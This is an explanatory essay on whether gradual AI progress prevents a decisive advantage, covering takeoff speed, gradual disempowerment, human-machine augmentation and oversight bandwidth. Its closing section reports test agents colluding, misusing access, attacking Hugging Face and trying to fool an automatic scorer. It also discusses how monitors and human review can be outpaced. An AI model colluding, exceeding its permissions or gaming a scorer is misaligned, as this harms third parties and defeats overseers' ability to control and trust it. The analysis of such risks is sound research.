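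Long-term systems may also be harder to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a reward for what they achieve. Suppose the reward comes only after the last step, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. About 37% of 100-step attempts will reach the reward, but only about one in 23,000 attempts of 1,000 steps will. A chess program can get around this by playing millions of games and going back to a position to try another move, but a company cannot go back ten years to try another strategy.

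The aided comparison also requires that people's tools do not work against them. Barak and Edelman argue that a system trained on short-term rewards will not normally develop long-term schemes. One of their examples is GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to predict the next word of human text. When writing a long passage, it could in theory improve its total score by repeating "blah", because after about ten repetitions another "blah" is very easy to predict. It doesn't, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

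This example is less reassuring for newer models. When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning had had little success outside games and other simple settings. Developers now use it widely to train models that reason and carry out multistep tasks. Rewarding a model at the end of a long task encourages planning across the whole task, an incentive that GPT-3's training lacked. Even so, most of these tasks are short-term by Barak and Edelman's definition. An agent may write code for hours, but its user can test the code when it finishes. Success at such tasks does not show that AI would be good at strategies that take years to judge.

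In the comments, one reader noted that an AI needs only one strategy that people can't match, while Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy. Another objected that scientists also work towards distant goals, while many chief executives think mainly about the next quarter. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture when it was far from clear that it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. This is a problem for the thought experiment because, if good research needs long-range judgement, the human-led firm has to choose between engineers who have it, and so are not short-term systems, and engineers who are worse than its rival's.

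The comparison still makes Bostrom's list of superpowers less one-sided. Barak and Edelman point out that hacking, technology research and economic productivity are mostly the work of engineers, scientists and managers, and short-term systems could do this work for people too. Such systems could help programmers use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program does what it should, much more widely. An AI that relied on hacking would then have fewer vulnerabilities to exploit.

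### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think the word "intelligence" hides an important distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. A program may pick shares better than any fund manager, but it cannot buy any until somebody connects it to a trading account.

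People have become far more powerful since the Stone Age without getting better brains. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human intelligence is special because people master tools, and they count AI among those tools. When people are compared with AI, better AI can therefore make both more capable.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, objected that humans evolved on the African savanna, so there is no reason to expect them to have reached the limit of what is possible at a modern task such as forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their claim was never based on biology. They accept that people without modern training or tools could not predict an election. Their claim is about trained forecasters who use polls and simple software, and who could improve further with better data and training.

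Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI. A new capability has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws may have to change. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan traces an example from language models to an AI code editor, then to individuals who make simple apps with it, and finally to software tailored to each person. People can delay the process or attach conditions at every stage. An AI does not get a permit or a customer by improving its own code. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence.

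Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge of AI partly because doing so will become their job. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises their essay as describing a division of labour in which people spend more and more of their working time directing and controlling AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think such control is possible even if an AI's goals do not match those of its users, and may not be especially hard.

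The distinction between capability and power explains why a very capable system might still have little power, but people can give it more. Companies give AI systems passwords, budgets and permission to act because this makes the systems more useful, and a cautious company may lose business to one that gives them more. If people give AI enough power, the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe will no longer constrain it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that their position is partly a recommendation.

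Slow adoption also creates a problem for the aided comparison. The guide mentions air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology even though the costs of not modernising are enormous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays to slow AI's effects on society. But an organisation that takes decades to modernise does not have last year's AI, and its defenders might have to face a hostile system with machines many generations old.

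### The argument in four premises

None of these authors makes the argument purely in terms of generations. Grace's tools could be as new as the agent, for example, and a short-term system could be newer than its long-term rival. If one compares each new AI system with the generation before it, the argument has four premises:

1. When a new AI system appears, people already hold the previous generation.
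2. People using the previous generation do nearly as well as the new system does alone.
3. Each step from one generation to the next is small, and a small gap in capability leads to only a small gap in outcomes.
4. Many different people and organisations hold the previous generation.

Therefore, nobody gains a decisive advantage.

A new system that is only slightly better than the previous generation may still have a large lead over people who don't have that generation. People can lose access quickly, as they did when the US government placed Claude Fable 5 under export controls, or their organisation may never have adopted the older model. The argument also depends on the older machines continuing to act in their users' interests.

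People with the older machines might get much less out of them than the machines could achieve alone, perhaps because people take too long to check each decision. The new system would still face older systems that were nearly as good, so no single AI would gain a decisive advantage, but AI systems as a group could outpace people. People could respond by letting their machines act without approval, but then only the machines would be keeping up. The result might be the world of many competing AIs that Yudkowsky warned about.

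The claim about small steps can fail in two ways. First, one generation might be far better than the last, as in a fast takeoff. People with the older machines would then be little better off than people with none, and the new system or its owner could gain a decisive advantage. Second, the steps might be small, but a small lead might be enough to win. For example, if two sides are searching for the same flaw in software they both use, the side that finds it a day earlier could win by shutting down the other's computers that day, even if the other side was nearly as good.

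If only a few organisations have the previous generation of AI, they may be safe while everyone else is not. A developer's new model might give it almost no advantage over its closest rival but an enormous one over a country whose best machines are five years old. On Anthropic's code test, a model only thirteen months old was of little use. This could end badly even if no AI escaped human control, because the company or state that owned the new system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone left behind.

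## The case that small steps can still end in a decisive advantage

Some writers accept that AI will improve gradually, with many people holding nearly the best machines at every stage, and still expect it to end badly. One reason is that a short lead matters more when progress is fast, so a rival with last year's AI might be as outmatched as a wooden warship facing an ironclad. The other is that if AI gradually takes over the work that governments and companies now need people for, these institutions may stop serving people, even though everybody has good machines and nobody is ahead.

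### A thirty-year lead in a faster world

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) assumed the kind of soft takeoff Christiano expected, 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution. He argued that even then there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would become able to take over the world.

His evidence comes from military history. He borrows the Elo rating from chess, in which a lead of 400 points gives the stronger player about a 90% chance of winning. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thinks one ship of a new type could sometimes have beaten all the old ships together.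 No state conquered the world, because several great powers advanced together and kept one another in check.

If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years' worth of it takes only 0.3 to 3 years. Kokotajlo concludes that a lead of that length would then be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and readers challenged the analogy. One argued that the German army of 1939 would have run out of fuel in 1910, because the world's industry could not yet supply it. The same reader mentioned Afghanistan, where the United States had far better weapons than its opponents but still failed to get the political outcome it wanted.

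Another reader pointed out that the thirty-year figure comes from great powers, which already held a large share of the world's resources. An AI project that spent a billion dollars a year in 2019 accounted for roughly a hundred-thousandth of world output, and would have had to double about 17 times to match the rest of the world. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with an even smaller share of the region's people and wealth, and ruled it three years later. But Cortés had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of his opponents, so his victory is weak evidence of what better weapons can do alone.

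### Keeping the lead

Kokotajlo uses a simple model to answer the common objection that a project could get years ahead only by innovating faster than everyone else combined. In the model, each project either publishes the ideas it discovers or keeps them secret. If the rest of the world publishes 900 ideas and the leader keeps 100 secret, the leader can use 1,000 ideas and everyone else only 900, although it made a tenth of the discoveries.

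Hoarding works only if the ideas stay secret. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they would still depend on people working in ordinary institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, but Kokotajlo thought a company could keep a secret for a few years more easily than a whole economy could for decades.

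A project that hoards its ideas also gives up income from selling them. Kokotajlo thought investors, a parent company or a government could support such a project for about five years. At the time, DeepMind was losing roughly a billion dollars a year, which its parent company covered.

Kokotajlo imagined the leading companies becoming secretive early in the takeoff. The front-runner starts a year ahead, but leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, six months equals 5 to 50 years of progress at the old speed. (Kokotajlo gives 15 to 150, which doesn't match his own speeds.) The lead therefore reaches his thirty-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

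The weaker projects could also unite against the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be hard, because AI research depended more on a few talented people talking face to face than on trade among millions. If a coalition did succeed, he would count it as one more project that might gain a decisive advantage. He argued that only a few people would control it, however many countries had joined.

### The step Kokotajlo withdrew

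In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew the claim that a project had a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for several years. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose two projects each gain 100 ideas a year, and the leader has 300 that its rival lacks, which puts the rival three years behind. Then public research speeds up, and both projects gain 1,000 ideas a year. The leader still has its 300 extra ideas, but the rival now needs less than four months to gain that many. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 extra ideas.

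Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. These cars represent projects that hoard everything they find. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the second soon trails by much less than three seconds. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the 20th century.

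He still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough during a soft takeoff, and that leads of this length are reasonably common today. He also thinks that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead. A company that produces much of its own progress loses less of its lead when public research speeds up. Grace's doubt about whether any project could supply so much of what it needs applies here too.

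One reader of the review suggested that technology might speed up much more than the social processes behind leaks and spying. Kokotajlo agreed that this would make hoarding easier than it was during the Industrial Revolution, but did not know whether this effect would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

The leader might also win through economic growth, without attacking anybody. Tom Davidson examines this route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. Today a country can turn extra output into more machines but not quickly into more workers. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country could build more workers too, and these would produce still more output. Davidson thinks growth would then become superexponential, meaning the growth rate itself would keep rising.

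He illustrates this with the equation *Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)*, where *Y₀* is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Under this equation, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If two trading blocs have starting outputs of 60 and 40, and *k* is 0.001 a year, the larger bloc starts out growing at 6% a year and the smaller at 4%.

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
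|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |

If both blocs grew at the same constant rate, the larger one's share would stay at 60%. Here it reaches 86%, although both blocs follow the same equation and neither leaps suddenly. Under this equation, the larger bloc's output becomes infinite before year 17, so a real economy could follow it only for a while.

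Trade limits who can do this. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the countries that produce the rest traded freely with one another, they would be the larger bloc. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to do this alone. Davidson thinks a country could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

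No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips in particular depend on suppliers in many places. Davidson accepts that cutting off trade would be expensive. But if it reduced everyone's output to a third, the leader's share of the total would stay the same. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

The objection he takes most seriously is that followers can copy what leaders discover, as Yudkowsky noted of China's rapid growth. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems easier to build, as it included a graph showing how performance rose when the model did more computing before answering.

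Purchases spread technology too. An American AI company could earn a lot by showing German workers how to build better robots in their existing factories, but the robots and the next generation of factories would then be in Germany. If several American companies competed for this business, the German firms might keep most of the gains. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales.

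Davidson therefore thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He considers it most likely that the United States and its allies would do this to authoritarian countries by extending their export controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized power in one country might also try.

An online commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected copying to become much harder once AI systems did all the research, because no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join a team of AI systems. The commenter thought even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a strict embargo.

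These conditions are demanding, because rivals would see the gap widening while they still had armies and AI systems nearly as good as the leader's. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis, but he does consider whether a winning bloc would hold together. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and people who foresee this might refuse to form the bloc in the first place. He suggests that a shared ideology could keep the bloc united, and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

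A single company would have a harder time than a country. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, at about $400 trillion. A company with a monopoly on the best AI might acquire $1 trillion of it. If it had nine months before a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AI can do all work as well as people, so he thought this growth unlikely. He later added that growth could be faster if AI first improved its own software very quickly.

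### Losing influence without losing a contest

The predecessor argument might be right that nobody gets far ahead if followers copy quickly and coalitions hold. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could still lose control permanently, even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument starts from two reasons why institutions serve people. People deliberately influence institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, and institutions need people to work, pay taxes and fight. The researchers think the second reason may matter more, but is easy to overlook because institutions have always needed people. In the United States, about 60% of economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence over what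 the economy produces.

Culture has depended on people too. Customs that badly harmed a community tended to disappear when that community failed. If AI systems create and spread most culture, harmful ideas might survive without a healthy human community to carry them.

Government is one example of how small steps could give AI a decisive advantage. Governments compete with one another, and AI offers them faster, cheaper administration. A democracy might adopt it gradually.

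1. AI systems do a growing share of the country's work, so the government gets more of its revenue from AI profits and less from its citizens' wages. It has less to gain from educating people or keeping them productive. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less.
2. The government automates much of its police and army. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and no government can afford to antagonise all of them. Automated forces remove this restraint, and AI surveillance helps the government stop protests before they grow.
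3. AI systems draft laws and help to interpret them. The laws become so complicated that citizens, and eventually politicians, need AI to understand them.

Elections continue throughout. Crime and petty corruption may fall, and public services may improve, so each step can look like a success. By the end, however, the government can ignore its citizens with much less harm to itself.

Excellent AI tools offer people little protection here, because people could lose influence without anyone defeating them. This would happen if the institutions around them no longer needed their work or consent. Even if every ministry and company had the newest AI, those that waited for human approval would face competitive pressure from those that didn't.

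Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps better than today, but control less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Neither outcome requires a single actor able to dominate the world, so neither is a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, but for most people the loss of control could be just as permanent.

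### Ownership, law and resistance

People could lose their wages and still have an income. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply written as rough notes, points out that people own the world's capital and could have AI systems invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to owners, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition among easily copied AI workers might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything earned above that.

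This protects people who own a lot of capital better than people who live on their wages. According to the reply, most people might lose power, but probably not everyone would. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies would still hold formal authority, and their AI systems, if honest, would warn them that they were losing control. A few dozen people could probably agree to stop. By the reply's estimate, extreme concentration of power among humans, or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals, is therefore about ten times as likely as all humans losing power despite well-behaved AI.

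Owning capital has not always preserved power, though. The English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs, according to an essay by Beren Millidge that Kulveit and colleagues cite. Owners also depend on a state that enforces their rights. If the state instead taxes AI to support everyone else, citizens rely on payments from a state that depends less and less on them. Kulveit and colleagues say this only shifts the burden from the economy to the state, which is itself under pressure to stop serving people.

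Formal authority can also become empty. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he does not decide how to spend them. However, the way English kings lost their power looks more like an open takeover than a gradual, unnoticed one, since Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a slow process leaves time to respond, with help from AI and better evidence than anyone has now. But its author tried to make the strongest opposing case and found it more convincing than expected. In that scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers who like to be flattered. Warnings about the long-term risks are available, but too many people choose systems that play those risks down. Those who insist on truthful AI adopt it more slowly and control less and less of the economy.

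Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts treat people as onlookers. People have repeatedly organised against new technology. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. The professionals AI threatens may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. A steady worldwide slide into powerlessness therefore seems unlikely to him, though serious social conflict could come first.

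Resistance could slow the process or reverse it in some countries. But the Luddites' direct effect was often short-lived, and a country that holds AI back may lose ground to one that doesn't. People would also have to act while institutions still needed them. A strike puts pressure on an employer who needs the strikers, and a protest can restrain a government whose soldiers might refuse to put it down. Both lose force as AI takes over the work of the strikers and the soldiers.

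## Augmenting people through machines that perceive and act for them

How long institutions will need people depends partly on how much people can do with machines. *Augmentation* means using machines to increase what a person can do, by processing what reaches the person's senses and carrying out the person's decisions. If it works well, one person can direct work that nobody could follow unaided. The predecessor argument depends on augmentation, because last year's AI helps its owners only if they can use its abilities in their own decisions.

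In augmentation, sensors collect data, a machine picks out what matters and displays it to a person, the person makes a choice, and a machine carries it out. For example, a bank's software might record ten million payments a day, and a model might pick out the 200 that look most like fraud. An analyst sees those 200 on a screen and decides which accounts to freeze, and the bank's computers block them everywhere within a second. Better technology can speed up every step except the analyst's.

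### Early plans for augmentation

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that he had tracked his own working time and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours putting results from different experiments into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He wanted computers to do the preparation while people set the goals, asked the questions and judged the results.

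Licklider's figure also implies a limit on how much a computer could have helped him. If it had done all the preparation instantly, he could have done almost seven times as much work. A better computer would have added nothing more, because he spent the other 15% of his time on his own thinking.

Licklider conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. He suggested that people might have 15 years to use their partnership with machines, though he added that it could be 10 or 500. He also noticed that in some automated systems the remaining people were there "more to help than to be helped".

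In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart treated a person's tools, language, methods and training as a single system. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick, which made writing slow and clumsy. He wanted the researchers who built better tools to be the first to use them, so that each improvement would help them make the next. This resembles Good's intelligence explosion, except that people still choose what to try at every step.

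Vinge called this approach *intelligence amplification*. In 1993 he thought it was an easier route to superhuman ability than building a separate AI, because it starts from a mind that already works.

### Flying by wire

Modern aircraft show how far the idea can go. In older aircraft, the pilot's controls move the surfaces on the wings and tail through cables and hydraulics, but in fly-by-wire aircraft they send signals to a computer, which controls the surfaces. When the pilot of an Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, pulls back the side-stick, the flight computers interpret this as a command for a certain upward force. They compare it with what the sensors measure and keep adjusting the surfaces to correct any difference. In normal operation, they also prevent the pilot from banking the aircraft beyond 67 degrees or raising the nose so far that the wings lose lift.

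The X-29, an experimental American jet that first flew in 1984, was so unstable that its computers had to adjust the controls up to 40 times a second. No human could have done that, but pilots flew the aircraft for years. They decided where it should go, and the computers turned each decision into thousands of small corrections.

A person can therefore control a machine that reacts much faster than any human, provided the machine interprets each command correctly. Aircraft designers can specify in advance what each command means because air follows fixed physical laws. An instruction such as "defend this network" leaves far more to the machine's judgement, and an attacker can study the machine's responses and change tactics.

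### About ten bits a second

Neuroscientists have tried to measure, in bits, how much a person can contribute in the middle of the chain. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and ten bits are enough to pick one item out of 1,024. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about ten bits a second, whether people are typing, playing video games or memorising cards.

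The method is to count how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. A fast typist presses ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. How hard the typist strikes each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. Typists slow down sharply when they type random letters, which each carry more information, so evidently their fingers could move faster than their minds can direct them.

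Competitive puzzles can be used to measure perception with hardly any movement. In blindfold speedcubing, the competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so a record holder who studied it for 5.5 seconds took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in nearly 18 bits a second. Zheng and Meister give higher rates for reading (28 to 45 bits a second) and for recognising an object in half a second (30 to 50).

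They derive the figure for the senses from the eye. A cone, a cell that detects light in daylight, can transmit about 270 bits a second. One eye has about six million cones, which together can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second. The ratio between what the senses take in, roughly a billion bits a second, and what the person does with it, ten bits a second, is 100 million.

The ratio depends a lot on where one measures. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits a second, so the eye has already discarded more than nine-tenths of the information. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an older table that puts vision at ten million bits a second and conscious processing at up to 40, a ratio of only 250,000. The comparison is also uneven, because the figure for typing leaves out whatever a reader could have predicted, while the figure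 for the eye is the most its cells could transmit.

For augmentation, the estimate of ten bits a second matters more than the ratio, and scientists dispute it as well. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle also accepts that perception and behaviour stay below 50 bits a second in many tasks, although he might be expected to favour a higher figure because his company makes brain implants.

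*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) uses the Rubik's cube to explain how people can do such complicated things at so low a rate. A skilled solver chooses only a few moves a second. Practised movements and reflexes handle the finger placement, grip and response to touch that each move requires, much as flight computers handle the details of flying for a pilot. Similarly, a few spoken words can convey a great deal because the listener already knows the language, the speaker and the situation.

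Ten bits a second therefore limits how many separate choices a person can make, but not how large the effects of those choices can be. One word can start an evacuation or sell a company. The limit matters most when nobody can reduce a task to a few choices.

### Brain–computer interfaces

Elon Musk founded Neuralink partly to get round this limit. He thinks people communicate with computers too slowly through their fingers, and that a direct link to the brain would let them work in symbiosis with AI. A brain–computer interface records signals from the brain and turns them into commands. Researchers have built interfaces that let people with paralysis write, speak and move a cursor, but none has let anyone communicate more bits per second than healthy people do with their hands and voices.

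In 2024 Neuralink reported that the first person with its implant had reached 8 bits a second in a cursor test, while its engineers reached about 10 with a mouse. Devices that need no surgery can be much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested a device worn on the head. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* describes a system that identifies, once every four seconds, which of ten targets the user has chosen.

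| Activity | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing with Brainfingers | 0.3–0.5 | *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* |
| Drawing through a visual interface | 0.83 at most | *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* |
| Writing through an implant, 90 characters a minute | 1.5 | Zheng and Meister |
| Speaking through an implant, 62 words a minute | about 5 | Zheng and Meister |
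| Pointing with a mouse | 4.8–6.4 | *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* |
| Moving a cursor through an implant | 8 | Neuralink |
| Typing, 120 words a minute | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Narrating in English, 160 words a minute | 13 | Zheng and Meister |

The researchers used different tests and formulas, so small differences in the table mean little. Estimates vary even for natural speech. Zheng and Meister cite a study of 17 languages that found 39 bits a second, three times the figure for English narration. That study assumed a listener who predicts each syllable only from the one before, which raises the calculated information per syllable.

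More electrodes would collect more data without necessarily helping the user communicate more. Jiang points out that an implant might pick up a word the user is reading silently or has decided not to say, or an action the user is about to cancel. Only the user can confirm which of these signals to send. Software that predicts the user's words can help considerably by reducing the number of confirmations, but Jiang expects confirmation to become the main constraint as the hardware improves. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain will exchange about ten bits a second with a computer, a rate that a telephone can already handle. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get past the speed limit on conscious thought. Jiang is more cautious, because nobody has yet measured whether people have a faster inner stream of plans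 and meanings that their bodies can't express.

Better filtering may help more than a faster connection. Zheng and Meister suggest that a computer could describe a scene aloud to a blind person, naming the people and objects that matter, instead of sending raw images into the visual system. The description needs only a few bits a second, but the listener learns only what the computer mentions.

### Thirty thousand agents

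Suppose an organisation runs 30,000 AI agents, and each needs one human decision an hour. If every decision takes a minute, they need 30,000 minutes of human attention an hour, or 500 people working at once. Covering all day in eight-hour shifts takes 1,500 people, plus more for weekends and holidays. This is still a large gain from augmentation, since each person on duty directs 60 agents.

But a minute is not long. *Leverage Laws* (2026) gives a formula for the time an exchange between a person and an agent takes, which one can write as:

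*time = (bits from the person ÷ the person's output rate) + (bits from the agent ÷ the person's reading rate)*

If the person reads at 28 bits a second and writes at 10, they can read about 280 words and write 20 in one minute, with no time left to think. If the agent has produced 100,000 words of notes, code and messages since the last decision, the person can read less than 0.3% of them in that minute, and the agent or another machine has to choose which part.

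Faster agents increase the load on the people who make decisions for them. If these agents did ten hours' work in one hour and still needed a human decision for each hour's worth of work, the organisation would need 5,000 people at a time. A better model might need fewer decisions from people, but only because it made more decisions itself.

The organisation could instead let the agents go ahead in routine cases and use a filter to send only 1% of decisions to people. That leaves 300 an hour, which would take five people at one minute each, or 25 people at five minutes each. But nobody would check the other 29,700 before the agents act. If one in 10,000 of those is harmful, the agents would carry out about three harmful decisions an hour.

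Five more people could check a random 1% of these decisions afterwards. On average they would find a harmful one every 34 hours, by which time the agents would have carried out about a hundred harmful decisions. That may be good enough for refunds, which a company can correct, but not for deleting backups or firing missiles. If the agents are copies of one model, a mistake that looks rare in testing could also happen everywhere on the same day when conditions change.

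People would still decide the rules, as Airbus engineers did when they set the limits on what a pilot can do, and one good rule can settle millions of cases. But the engineers could test their limits against well-understood physics, whereas an organisation that delegates business or military decisions has to write rules for situations it has never seen.

### Quick decisions and slow ones

Grace is unsure how much it matters that there may be no tool equivalent to an agent, or that an agent can fit every step to the final goal. She expects people to keep using tools less smoothly than they use their own minds, but thinks this matters mainly for brief, fast and unimportant tasks.

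Grace gives the example of arithmetic. People who can multiply quickly in their heads may do it all the time in the supermarket, and so buy cheaper groceries than people who would have to get out a calculator. For a large financial decision that takes weeks, everyone can do the sums, because the few seconds spent getting out a calculator hardly matter. She therefore thinks agents may be far ahead in quick exchanges with people and in strategic situations that change rapidly, while people with tools stay close behind in large, slow tasks such as advanced science.

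But a large task often consists of many small ones. During a research project that lasts years, scientists make a huge number of quick choices about what to read, which error to fix and which result to check again. If a project involves 100,000 such choices and using a tool adds a minute to each, the delay is nearly 1,700 hours, most of a working year. Scientists can avoid this by leaving the small choices to the machine and keeping the large ones. Grace may then still be right that people can decide the direction of the research, although they would know less about how it reached its results.

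Important decisions that must be made quickly are harder. A person who has two minutes to respond to a cyberattack can't study the problem first, and the stakes are too high to dismiss. Someone has to either write rules for the response beforehand or trust the machine to decide.

### Relying on the machine's account

People who see and act through machines need those machines to give accurate information and carry out commands, and a simple fault can prevent this. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, a fly-by-wire Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot switched off, and the flight computers stopped protecting the plane against stalling. One pilot then raised the nose until the plane stalled.

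French accident investigators found that the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalling, because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the readings. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. After the autopilot switched off, the crew had less than five minutes to work out which instruments to trust before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

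Those computers had no goals of their own. An AI adviser whose goals differed from its user's might leave out information to serve its own goals, and a user who reads 280 words out of 100,000 would have trouble noticing.

Szabo recognised that his forecast of a world full of specialised machines depended on people keeping control of the ones they owned. He called this a security assumption and admitted that owners already lost control of some computers to malicious software. But he thought the assumption made the intelligence and goals of machines largely irrelevant. If people could protect their property as well as the best encryption protects a message, no program could break in, however clever, because the calculation would take too long.

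Encryption protects a bank account from a program that lacks the key, but not from one that the owner has given the key so that it can pay the bills. Szabo's locks would therefore do much less to restrain a person's own machine than to keep out a stranger's.

Grace thinks distrust of AI could work in people's favour. An agent with slightly wrong goals does slightly worse work. Even an agent with the right goals is a risk to its employer as long as nobody can verify them. So if an agent is only a little better than a person with simpler tools, employers may prefer the person when trust matters. This would slow the loss of human control. But the person's tools would have to be more trustworthy than the agent, and a tool built on the same model may have the same faults.

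### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate, and they published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, using several of its models, to test whether they could exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. By mistake, some had impossible tasks.

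While looking for ways to cheat, many of these agents discovered that other agents were running at the same time. They communicated by misusing access they had for another purpose. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. It thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could pass without solving the task.

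Besides copying one another, the agents divided up work. One acted as coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and agents that accepted these often passed parts of the work on. Some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. METR says the agents together reached milestones none could have reached alone.

This weakens any version of the predecessor argument that relies on AI systems to keep one another in check. An organisation might use one group of agents to watch another and assume the two are independent, when they could share an aim. The shared aim was unusually strong here, because a general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent that had an impossible task, and no agent lost anything if another passed. Agents that trade shares for competing firms are in a different position, because one firm's gain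 is often another's loss.

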